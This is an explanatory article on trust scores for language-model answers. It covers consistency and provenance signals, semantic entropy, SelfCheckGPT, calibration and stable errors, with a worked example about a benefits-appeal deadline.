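# Trust scores for language model answers: using agreement and source records to detect errors and trigger corrections

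## What is a trust score for a language model's answer?

A trust score is a number that a computer system attaches to an answer from a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The score either estimates the probability that the answer is right or only ranks answers by how likely they are to be right. Developers use it to catch errors before a reader acts on them. When the score is too low, the system can search again, revise the answer, pass the case to a person or decline to answer. The system can compute the score from agreement, meaning whether the model gives the same answer when asked again, and from a record of where the answer came from, including the documents the model drew on and the steps that led to the final text.

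### Why one question gets several answers

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a raw score for each token in its vocabulary and turns those scores into probabilities. The usual formula gives token *i* the probability

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the token's raw score and T is a setting known as the temperature. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Two runs of the same question can therefore part ways at a single draw.

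Suppose a model has produced "You must appeal within" and assigns a probability of 0.7 to "30", 0.2 to "60" and 0.1 to "14" as the next word. At a temperature of 1, ten runs will give roughly seven 30s, two 60s and one 14. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, which raises "30" to about 0.91. As the temperature approaches zero, the model gives "30" every time. The answers then all agree, but 30 days is no more likely to be the correct deadline than before.

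How much repeated answers vary depends heavily on the model. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 elementary tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture, and ran each task six times at the providers' default settings. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, the average chance that at least one of four tries succeeds was 83.6%, and the chance that all four succeed was 52.6%. The 31-point difference is how often four tries include both right and wrong answers. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest model in the test, the difference was 0.4 points. The team chose tasks that tripped models up, so the figures are a poor guide to failure rates in ordinary use. An operator who asks each model four times can learn a good deal from disagreement among the small model's answers but much less from disagreement among Astra's, because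 Astra's few failures are nearly all on tasks it fails on every try.

### What counts as a hallucination, and how often it happens

A hallucination is a statement by a model that reads plausibly but is false or unsupported by its sources. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) connects factual hallucinations to the probabilistic design just described, which favors coherent and fluent text over correct text. The survey also separates statements that contradict a source from statements that go beyond it. An answer that names Charles Dickens as the author of *Pride and Prejudice* contradicts the source. An answer that names the right author and adds that she finished the manuscript in 1797 may be correct, but the date is unsupported if the source doesn't include it. A check against sources will therefore lower the scores of true statements that the sources omit.

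On the results page of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from a company that benchmarks AI models, the lowest hallucination rate in late 2026 belongs to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium reasoning setting: 4%. That number is easy to misread. The test has 3,000 open questions, which each model answers once and without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, set out the original design: the prompt instructs the model to answer only if it is confident, and a second model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The rate is then

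hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate excludes questions the model answers correctly. It measures how often the model gives a wrong answer to the remaining questions instead of declining.

The share of answers that are wrong differs from the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that the model, at its high reasoning setting, answered 58% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 11%. That rate applies to the remaining 42% of questions, so the model answered about 4.6% of all questions wrongly. Leaving partial answers aside, roughly 7% of the answers it gave were wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the benchmark on accuracy with 79% correct and has a net score of 67. The net score is the share correct minus the share incorrect, so Fable must be wrong on about 12% of all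 questions, more than twice Gemini 4 Carbon's share. That puts Fable's hallucination rate near 57%.

These are hard questions, and an assistant with a search tool would do better on many of them. In any case, a benchmark rate describes a model's performance over thousands of questions, and someone reading one answer needs to know how reliable that answer is. A trust score is meant to provide that estimate.

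### The appeal deadline

For example, a claimant might ask the language model assistant on a benefits office's website how long she has to appeal a decision. The system samples ten answers, of which seven give 30 days, two give 60 and one gives 14. It also retrieves four web pages. Three give 30 days, but two of those are copies of the other. The fourth is the office's official page, which correctly gives 60 days.

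The most common answer is therefore wrong. A claimant on day 40 who reads "30 days" will give up an appeal she still has time to make.

A consistency signal measures how much a system's answers agree in meaning when a question is repeated, rephrased or given to different models. The simplest version is the share of sampled answers in the largest group with the same meaning, here 0.7. A common alternative, semantic entropy, measures how spread out the answers are across all the groups. If an answer has several sentences, the system can compute the signal separately for each claim, or single checkable statement.

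The other input is a provenance signal, which is any measure the system computes from a provenance record, such as whether a cited passage supports a claim. The record stores the sources, model version, prompts, tool calls and steps that produced the answer, and standard formats for it exist. Three of the four pages support 30 days, so counting pages gives a signal of 0.75. But those three pages repeat one origin, so they don't count as separate evidence, a problem called source dependence. Merging the copies leaves one origin for 30 days and one for 60, which lowers the signal to 0.5. That is still too high for the wrong answer, 30 days, because it gives an unofficial page the same weight as the office's own.

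Using both signals makes sense because each can miss errors. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, the strictest measure required a model to succeed on four tries at each of four closely related tasks. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model failed on all six runs, and half from tasks that it failed only some of the time. Repeating a question is well suited to exposing intermittent errors. It is much weaker at exposing consistent failure, though it can still help when the wrong answers differ. Checking against sources is limited by the quality of the outside material, as Alansari and Luqman observe. The appeal question has both problems, because most samples give the same wrong number and a plain page count supports it.

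### From answer to log entry

For this case, we can use a deliberately crude rule in which the trust score is the average of the two signals and the threshold is 0.65. The trigger is the rule that starts a corrective action when the score falls below the threshold.

If the system counts every page, including the copies, the score is (0.7 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.725. This is above the threshold, so the assistant sends the wrong answer, "30 days". A wrong answer that passes the threshold is called a missed error.

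If the system merges the copies, the score is (0.7 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.60, and the trigger fires. The corrective action might be a new search limited to the office's own site, after which the assistant answers "60 days". It might also be abstention, in which the assistant withholds the answer and gives the claimant a caseworker's phone number.

Either way, the system writes a log entry. A useful entry includes the question, all ten samples, the four pages and when they were retrieved, the finding that two were copies, the model version, both signals, the score, the threshold, the action and the final text the claimant saw. An auditor can use it to recompute the 0.60 and see that the outcome depended entirely on how the system counted the two copied pages.

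The opposite mistake is a false alarm, a right answer that the score flags as suspect. If the official page also gave 30 days, and 30 were correct, both origins would support the answer, the provenance signal would be 1, and the score would be 0.85. The answer would pass a threshold of 0.65, but an office that had set the threshold at 0.9 would stop it, and a caseworker would spend time confirming a correct answer. Raising the threshold can only reduce missed errors and add false alarms. Detectors in published tests make both kinds of mistake. Before putting the system into service, an operator can look for a tolerable balance on a calibration set, a collection of answers whose correctness is already known.

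### Ranking, probability and the trust a user feels

A score of 0.60 does not mean an answer has a 60% chance of being right, because the averaging rule does not make the score a probability. Likewise, agreement among seven of ten samples does not mean a 70% chance of being right. The samples all come from one model, so they show how that model tends to answer and don't count as seven independent pieces of evidence.

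A score can still be useful if it only puts answers in a sensible order. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers score 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible right-wrong pairs (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving all five scores would leave their order and the AUROC unchanged, but anyone reading the scores as probabilities would draw quite different conclusions.

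A score works as a probability only if it is calibrated, which means, for example, that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right. A calibrated score can still rank answers poorly. If a system gives every answer 0.8 and 80% of them are right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because the scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. An office that only wants to send the worst tenth of its answers to caseworkers needs a good ranking, but one that wants to promise claimants an error rate below 2% also needs calibrated scores.

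Reliability is also separate from the trust a user feels. An evaluator can measure reliability by checking answers against the truth, whereas a user's trust may depend on the tone of the text or the links below it. The claimant who sees "30 days" in a firm sentence with three links below it, for example, has every reason to feel reassured. Fluency is a poor guide to reliability. Alansari and Luqman point out that early language models' errors were easier to spot because the text was often nonsense, while modern models make their mistakes in good prose. Expressions of doubt are not much better as a warning. In the tasks that models failed in tests by Kelly and colleagues, Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives 39% of the time, Google's 14% and OpenAI's 7%. The team did not label hedging in correct answers, so these figures cannot show whether doubt is a sign of error, but they do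 show that a reader who relies on tone will get far fewer warnings from some companies' models than from others'.

### An early design: TrustScore

*TrustScore* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines a consistency check with a fact check. The consistency check gives the model a multiple-choice question whose options are its own answer, three false alternatives and "None of the above". The software builds the alternatives by replacing the most informative words in the answer, starting with names, with similar ones. It repeats the test with new alternatives, up to a fixed number of rounds. The check returns 1 if the model picks its original answer every time, but stops and returns 0 as soon as the model picks anything else. In the appeal case, the assistant might have to choose among 30, 45, 90 and 14 days and "None of the above", then choose again with 30 listed among different numbers.

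The fact check retrieves evidence from a knowledge base and uses a separate model to judge whether that evidence supports the answer. When the two checks conflict, the fact check takes priority.

The team tested the design on 1,000 questions from five public datasets. Three models answered each question, and human annotators marked all 3,000 answers correct or incorrect. The models were already modest in 2024 and are far behind today's. The table gives the correlation between each score and the annotators' marks, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

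| Score | FLAN-T5-XXL | LLaMA-7B | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency check alone | 0.313 | 0.133 | 0.353 |
| Fact check alone | 0.593 | 0.533 | 0.449 |
| Both combined | 0.613 | 0.539 | 0.484 |

The main result was that the combination beat the fact check for every model, though by small margins of 0.020, 0.006 and 0.035. Most of the predictive power came from the evidence, and the consistency check was mainly useful where no evidence was available. There it did better than the other automatic scores that Zheng and colleagues tried without reference answers, several of which correlated slightly negatively with the human verdicts. A correlation also doesn't give an operator the false-alarm rate or the rate of missed errors at a particular threshold, both of which are needed for deployment.

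Giving the fact check priority makes sense when the evidence is good, but on the appeal question the evidence could be wrong. If the knowledge base held the three unofficial pages but not the official one, the evidence would support "30 days". If the model also picked "30 days" in every round, this wrong answer would get the highest trust score the design can give.

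## How is agreement among repeated answers turned into a score?

The consistency check in TrustScore gives only 0 or 1, so a model that changes its answer once gets the same score as one that never settles on an answer. Most other methods measure how often or how widely the answers differ. The simplest compare final answers as strings, while later ones try to compare their meanings.

### Counting votes

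Majority voting began as a way to choose an answer, not to score one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, showed a model a few worked problems with the reasoning written out, gave it a new problem and sampled 40 solutions. Their software ignored the reasoning, read off whatever followed "The answer is", and returned the most common result:

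chosen answer = the *a* that maximizes Σ_i 1(a_i = a)

Here 1(a_i = a) equals 1 if sample *i* ended in answer *a* and 0 otherwise. The method relies on the idea that correct reasoning can reach the same answer in several ways, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, voting raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

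The agreement share is the winning answer's votes divided by the number of samples, which is 0.7 in the appeal example. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability that the model assigned to the whole solution. Accuracy hardly changed (74.1%), because the model assigned nearly the same probability to all its solutions.

Voting works only if software can identify answers that mean the same thing. This is easy for a number at the end of a math problem but harder for a claimant's question, where a plain text comparison would count "30 days", "thirty days" and "you have 30 days from the date on the letter" as three different answers.

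### Testing each sentence against other samples

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) scores longer text one sentence at a time. The system first generates the response that the user will see, at temperature 0. It then samples 20 more responses to the same prompt at temperature 1 and checks each sentence of the main response against all of them. The method needs only the text of the responses, so it also works on models available only through a company's interface.

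In the easiest variant to follow, a language model reads one sampled response and then the sentence being tested, and answers whether the response supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average over the samples, and a high score suggests a hallucination. With the ten samples in the appeal example, "You have 30 days to appeal" would get seven "Yes" answers and three "No" answers, for a score of 0.3. If the main response had been "You have 14 days to appeal", the score would be 0.9.

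Another variant replaces the language model with an entailment model, a smaller program that reads two texts and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers also call this task natural language inference. SelfCheckGPT uses only the raw scores for entailment (z_e) and contradiction (z_c):

P(contradict) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c))

and averages the result over the samples. The remaining three variants look for the most similar sentence in each sample, build multiple-choice questions from the response and see whether the samples lead to the same answers, or train a simple word-sequence model on the samples and measure how improbable the sentence is under it.

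The choice of variant matters for details that the samples leave out. Suppose the main response adds that appeals must be in writing, and no other sample mentions this. The yes-or-no variant gives that sentence a score of 1, the worst possible, even if the sentence is true. The entailment variant discards the "neither" label, so its score depends on two raw scores that may both be weak.

For the original test, GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, and annotators marked 1,908 sentences and found errors in 73% of them. Manakul and colleagues reported that their method detected the errors considerably better than scores based on GPT-3's token probabilities, as measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. On this measure, random scoring gets a value equal to the share of errors, here 0.73. In *Consistency Is the Key*, Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025) later ran the yes-or-no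 variant on the same passages with two small open models, and got 0.92 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.90 with Qwen2.5 7B. Those are good results, but less impressive than they look because the random baseline is already 0.73.

### Semantic entropy

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) simplified the method and tested it more widely.

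The software runs an entailment model in both directions and groups two answers only if each implies the other. "The deadline is 30 days from the date on the letter" implies "The deadline is 30 days", but the reverse fails because the shorter answer doesn't give a starting date. The software puts the question in front of each answer before comparing them, since "30 days" alone doesn't state anything.

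The first answer starts a group. The software compares each later answer with one member of every existing group, adds it to a group if the two answers entail each other, and starts a new group if it matches none. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but this method usually takes far fewer comparisons. It is safe as long as the judgments are consistent, so that if A matches B and B matches C, A also matches C.

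The score is the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

where p_c is the share of probability that falls in group *c*. Kuhn and colleagues computed it from the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers in the group. Farquhar and colleagues showed that simply counting the answers works about as well, which makes the method usable when a provider doesn't reveal probabilities. For the appeal question, the counts give shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1:

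H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 ≈ 0.80

The unit is the nat, which is used with natural logarithms. The highest value possible with ten samples is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, which occurs when they all disagree. Dividing 0.80 by ln 10 gives 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Unlike the vote share, entropy depends on how the minority answers are distributed. If seven of ten samples answer "30 days", the vote share is 0.7 regardless of what the other three say. The entropy is 0.61 nats if those three agree on a single rival answer and 0.94 nats if they give three different deadlines.

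However, this entropy scores the question rather than a particular answer. Farquhar and colleagues generated the answer to be judged separately, at a temperature of 0.1, and computed the entropy from ten other samples. If that separate answer were "14 days", the entropy would still be 0.80, even though only one sample in ten agreed with it. SelfCheckGPT would score that answer differently from one that most samples agreed with.

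### When the grouping goes wrong

Everything after the grouping step is arithmetic, so any error in the groups carries over into the score. The table shows the appeal example with correct groups and with two possible mistakes.

| Grouping of the ten answers | Shares | Largest share | Entropy in nats | Entropy divided by ln 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
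| "30 days" wrongly merged with "60 days" | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| "30 days" wrongly split in two | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.28 | 0.56 |

The wrong merge is the dangerous one because it hides the only correct answers and greatly overstates the model's confidence. Under the crude rule from the appeal example, the merge raises the trust score from 0.60 to 0.70, above the threshold of 0.65, so the assistant sends the claimant the wrong deadline.

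Kuhn and colleagues use the same shares to illustrate a correct merge. Their hypothetical model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. Treating all three wordings as different gives 0.94 nats, while merging the two that mean Paris gives 0.33. The formula gives the same result for the wrongly merged deadlines, so an auditor has to check which answers were grouped together.

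The software can also separate answers that belong together. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about the launch of a British television service, to which the model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The software put these in separate groups and flagged a reliable answer as suspect. Whether a missing day matters depends on what the user needs, and an entailment model has no information about that. In a check of 300 hand-labeled answers, the entailment model in the 2023 work agreed with people 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on the other.

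### The original results

The 2023 experiments used OPT, a family of open models from Meta, with up to 30 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). The largest model answered about 8,000 trivia questions from memory and about 8,000 questions about a supplied passage, with ten samples per question. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on the trivia questions and 0.77 on the passage questions. Counting the groups gave 0.79 and 0.66. On trivia, much of the signal is visible in the number of groups alone, which averaged 1.9 when the model answered correctly and 3.9 when it answered wrongly.

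Farquhar and colleagues ran a broader test in 2024 on six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, using 400 test questions from each of five datasets. The datasets covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, real search queries and simple math. The team withheld the supporting passages because the models would otherwise have made too few errors to study.

Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, meaning it put about one in five pairs of right and wrong answers in the wrong order. Entropy computed from token probabilities without grouping reached 0.691, so grouping added about 0.10. Asking the model to judge whether its own answer is true reached 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activations reached 0.687.

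The 2024 work also narrowed the method's target to "confabulations", the team's word for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Semantic entropy is not designed to detect mistakes learned from bad training data, which a model can repeat every time.

### Splitting long answers into claims

A paragraph can contain both correct and incorrect claims, so a single score for the whole text isn't very useful. Resampling the paragraph and comparing the versions sentence by sentence doesn't solve this, because one version of a biography may discuss the subject's family where another discusses her career, and those sentences differ without contradicting each other.

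Farquhar and colleagues got around this by turning each claim back into questions. They tested the procedure on short biographies of 21 people that GPT-4 had written. It works as follows:

1. A language model lists the separate factual claims in the text.
2. For each claim, it writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer.
3. The original model gives three new short answers to each question.
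4. The software computes the semantic entropy of those three answers plus the original claim.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

For the sentence "You have 30 days to appeal and must write to the office", the list would contain one claim about the deadline and another about how to appeal. The system might then generate the question "How must a claimant submit an appeal?" and get new answers that vary between letter, phone and online form. The deadline could get a good score while the instruction to write gets a bad one.

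The 21 biographies contained 150 claims, and the team found 45 of them wrong. The claim-by-claim entropy separated right claims from wrong ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Question writing was the main source of errors, since some questions missed the point of the claim. The procedure also takes a lot of computation. Each claim needs 18 new answers, so a biography with seven claims needs 126, plus the calls that produce the claims and questions.

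Software can instead compare lists of claims. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) sampled five responses to each question and measured the agreement between two responses as the number of claims they share divided by the number of different claims across both. If one response gives "30 days" and "in writing" while the other gives "30 days" and "by phone", they share one claim out of three. Across four small models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, this measure reached an AUROC of 0.638. Semantic entropy did worse on these models, tending to assign higher risk to correct answers than to wrong ones. An operator using a model that small should check on labeled examples that the score assigns higher risk to wrong answers.

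### Rephrased questions and second models

Instead of repeatedly sampling answers to the same question, a system can reword the question and compare the answers. For the appeal case, it might ask "How long do I have to challenge a benefits decision?" and "What is the time limit for a benefits appeal?" If it generates each answer at temperature 0, any disagreement comes from the wording rather than from random sampling. However, a paraphrase may slightly change what is being asked. "How soon should I appeal?" could be read as a request for advice, and the answer "as soon as possible" wouldn't conflict with a 60-day limit.

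Gupta and colleagues tested SAC3, a published detector that compares answers to rephrased questions. With five samples per question, it did worse in five of six comparisons than the yes-or-no variant of SelfCheckGPT, which had 20. The comparisons therefore can't show whether rephrasing or the smaller number of samples was responsible.

ConFactCheck checks a finished answer by asking questions about its key facts, such as names and numbers. A small model writes one question for each fact, and a language model answers the questions at low temperature. This can be the model that wrote the text or a different one with different training. A separate judge model then compares the new answers with the original facts. If they match, a statistical test still flags the fact when the token probabilities suggest that the model was nearly undecided. A sentence's score is the share of its facts that are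 flagged.

One failure that Gupta and colleagues describe shows why the unit of scoring matters. Asked which building was once the State, War, and Navy Building, a model correctly named the Eisenhower Executive Office Building but added that it was built in 1952. It was actually built between 1871 and 1888. ConFactCheck flagged the date and therefore the whole paragraph. Because the benchmark had labeled the answer correct, this counted as a false alarm, even though the method had found a real error.

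### How many samples, and at what temperature?

Ten samples have been enough in most of this work. In the most direct recent test, *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) ran SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy with 10, 15 and 20 samples on three models of 7 to 24 billion parameters, and the AUROC barely changed.

That finding concerns the average over thousands of questions, and a single score is much noisier. If a model answers "30 days" with probability 0.7, the share of ten samples giving that answer has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so shares of 0.6 or 0.8 are common. Twenty samples reduce the standard deviation to about 0.10. Small samples can also miss an answer. If "60 days" has a probability of 0.2, it is missing from about 11% of sets of ten samples and 33% of sets of five. This noise matters less to an operator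 who ranks a large batch of answers than to one who acts on every score near a threshold.

The best sampling temperature is less clear. Kuhn and colleagues found that 0.5 worked best on their trivia questions. Higher temperatures made answers more varied, which helps reveal uncertainty, but also less accurate. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1.0 and did not find the method very sensitive to the details. More recent experiments have used 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0, but with different models and questions, so comparing their results gives little evidence about the best setting.

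An operator who changes the temperature also needs to choose a new threshold. In the appeal example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the expected entropy from 0.80 to about 0.35 nats.

### What the extra answers cost

*Decoding Memories* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that detectors that compare several responses often need 5 to 10 times as much computation as producing one answer. Grouping the responses adds little, because the entailment model can be far smaller than the model under test. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors of several kinds and also found that gathering the evidence often takes most of the computation.

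Gao and colleagues' Decoding Memory Pipeline reduces the computation needed to sample several answers. Sampled answers to one question often begin alike, for example with "The deadline for an appeal is". The pipeline stores the raw token scores from earlier samples. When a new sample starts with the same words, the pipeline draws the next token from the stored scores instead of running the model again. This part of the pipeline leaves the probabilities of all possible answers unchanged.

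Two further steps avoid more model runs but alter the probabilities. If the model gave a token a probability above 0.8, the software reuses that token. It also lowers the temperature for words that seem to contribute little to the answer, so that more samples follow the same sentence pattern. In one test on trivia questions, the exact step alone avoided 57% of the model runs, and all the steps together avoided 67%.

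In the main experiments, with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on four sets of questions, the speed-up was between 1.9 and 2.8 times, slightly below the headline figure of "up to 3x". Averaged over seven detectors, the AUROC fell by at most 0.005 and sometimes rose. Results for individual detectors varied more, and SelfCheckGPT dropped from 0.651 to 0.601 in one case. The pipeline also needs extra memory and access to the model's raw scores, so it suits an operator that runs its own model, and a customer who pays a provider for each answer cannot use it.

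Asking fewer questions can also reduce computation. ConFactCheck made an average of 3.8 calls per answer, against 20 for SelfCheckGPT. With Llama 3.1 8B, however, this only cut the time from SelfCheckGPT's 13.35 seconds to 9.51. Another method, which took ten samples and used the model's internal states, needed 4.89 seconds, so the number of calls is a poor guide to waiting time. ConFactCheck was also somewhat less accurate on three of the four datasets with that model.

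### Languages with little training data

A benefits office may have to answer in languages that are rare in a model's training data. Datta and colleagues tested this on four open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, using factual questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, and school and university exam questions in all of these except Urdu. The table gives averages for about 2,500 questions per language on the capitals of countries and regions. The last three rows are AUROC values.

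| | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 77% | 64% | 32% | 28% | 26% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| SelfCheckGPT (word-sequence variant) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Classifier on internal activations | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

The team mainly concludes that detectors lose far less performance outside English than the models they check. This holds best for the classifier, which learned from labeled answers in each language. It holds less well for semantic entropy, whose advantage over guessing shrinks from 0.21 in English to 0.11 in Bengali and 0.09 in Urdu. Its score falls less on questions about which country a place is in, from 0.77 in English to 0.70 in both other languages, and hardly falls on questions about official languages.

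Part of the drop may come from how it was measured. The team grouped answers with a multilingual similarity score instead of an entailment model, and it marked an answer correct if it contained the reference text. In a manual check of the questions about capitals, this marking rule agreed with a person 90% of the time in English but only 80 to 82% in the three South Asian languages. The disagreements often arose because a correct answer used a variant spelling, and marking such answers incorrect makes any detector look worse.

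Even a detector that works equally well in every language would leave Bengali speakers worse off. Suppose it passes 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. About 13% of the answers that reach users would be wrong at the English accuracy of 77%, compared with 56% at the Bengali accuracy of 28%.

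## Which errors does agreement fail to reveal?

A model that has learned a falsehood tends to repeat it. Suppose the model behind the benefits assistant learned from hundreds of outdated web pages that claimants have 30 days to appeal. All ten samples might then give "30 days". The answer would be wrong even though the agreement share would be 1 and the semantic entropy 0, the best possible values.

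The main objection to consistency signals is that they miss wrong answers the model gives consistently. They measure whether an answer is stable, which helps to find errors only because right answers tend to be more stable than wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and that 60 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones are stable. A system that flags every unstable answer catches 15 errors and raises 10 false alarms. It misses the other 15 errors, and taking more samples won't expose them.

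The value of agreement therefore depends on what share of a model's errors are stable. GPT-6.2 Astra's consistent failures in the tests by Kelly and colleagues suggest that this share may be high for the strongest models, although the wrong answers may differ from one another.

### Same accuracy, different errors

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, studied stability in 16 open models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They changed each prompt in ways that should not affect the answer. For Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, they put the answer options in 20 different orders. For TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, they shuffled the six worked examples before each question 50 times. For Wiki-FACTOR, in which the model picks the true continuation of a Wikipedia passage, they used software to write ten paraphrases.

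The researchers treat an answer as stable if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt have at least an 80% chance of producing the same answer. With 20 versions, at least 18 must produce the same answer.

Llama2-13B-Chat, a Meta model from 2023, answered about 35% of the Med-HALT questions correctly, with a standard deviation of only 0.42 percentage points across the 20 orders. (The paper's text gives 0.23, but its tables list that figure for a different model.) Yet the model's answer changed with the order on about 60% of the questions. Ganesh and colleagues use the term "prompt multiplicity" for cases where several prompts give nearly the same accuracy but different answers to individual questions. Anyone who looks only at accuracy will miss this, because newly right answers cancel out newly wrong ones.

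A question counts toward the 60% if just one of the 20 orders changes its usual answer, so the figure can be high even when such changes are rare. If each order had only a 5% chance of changing the usual answer, about 64% of the questions would count.

Llama3-8B-Instruct had almost the same accuracy on Med-HALT, but its answers changed on only 31% of the questions, so asking again would expose far fewer of its errors. In one question it got wrong, a pregnant woman has symptoms that lead to a test for Lyme disease. The model repeatedly chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, over the safer amoxicillin. The base version of the model also got the question wrong, but its choice varied with the order of the options, so a consistency signal could have flagged the error.

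Whether an error is stable also depends on the subject. Errors on TruthfulQA were mostly stable, while those on Med-HALT were much more often unstable. When asked who first refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement, Llama3-8B-Instruct consistently named Rosa Parks. Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier, but the popular version of the story names Parks. An appeal deadline that changed last year could cause the same kind of error, because most pages in the training data would still give the old deadline.

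### Do detection scores follow truth or stability?

Ganesh and colleagues also tested four detection scores. The first uses the probability of the chosen option, and the second uses the spread of probability over all the options. The third compares the model's internal representation of the question with and without the answer. The fourth uses the probability the model assigns to "Yes" when prompted to say whether its answer is correct.

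For each of the 16 models, the team averaged a score separately over the right and wrong answers. They then used a statistical test to check whether the difference between the two averages was consistently in the same direction across models. They did the same for stable and unstable answers.

The four scores and three main question sets give 12 combinations. Scores differed significantly (at the usual 5% level) between stable and unstable answers in 11 of them, but between right and wrong answers in only six. On TruthfulQA, where most errors are stable, none of the four scores differed significantly between right and wrong answers.

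The team's conclusion that these techniques detect consistency and not correctness is too strong, because half of the comparisons did find a difference between right and wrong answers. The test also shows only whether the models share a tendency, so a score could rank individual answers better than these averages suggest, as the team acknowledges. None of the four scores resamples answers, so the test is only indirect evidence about semantic entropy or vote shares. The models, released between 2021 and 2024, also picked from fixed options instead of writing their own answers. The TruthfulQA finding is the one that should carry over: a score based on a model's own uncertainty is weakest where the model has learned a common mistake.

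### Training can make wrong answers more certain

A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and to give answers that people prefer. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their further-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's *n* tokens:

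confidence = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n)^(1/n)

The base models each gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, while the trained versions each gave between 560 and 2,061. Confident right answers became more common too, but the share of confident answers that were wrong still rose, from 3 or 4% in the base models to between 11 and 26% in the trained ones. The prompts also differed, because the base models were given sample questions and answers. Removing the chat formatting from the trained models' prompts narrowed the gap, but three trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions.

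Tülu 3 is an openly documented series of models built on Llama 3.1 8B, so researchers can follow the change through each stage of training.

| Stage of training | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After imitating example answers | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After learning from preferred and rejected answers | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
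| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Huang and colleagues trace part of the increase to the formula used in the third stage. For each pair of answers, training minimizes

loss = −ln σ(βΔ)

where σ is the function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), β is a positive constant, and Δ measures how much more the model now favors the preferred answer than it did before this stage. The loss keeps shrinking as Δ grows and never reaches a minimum. Training therefore keeps widening the gap even when the model doesn't know the fact in question. To test this explanation, the team capped the gap while training Mistral-7B. After eight passes over the training data, the capped version made 35% fewer confident errors than the ordinary one. After a single pass the reduction was only 2%, so the explanation has the most support for long training runs.

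When the team sampled ten new answers at a temperature of 0.7, about 68% of these confident errors persisted in Mistral-7B and 72% in Qwen3-8B, while the correct answer appeared in only 7% and 6% of samples, respectively. Answers varied more at a temperature of 1, but the correct one still appeared in only about one sample in nine.

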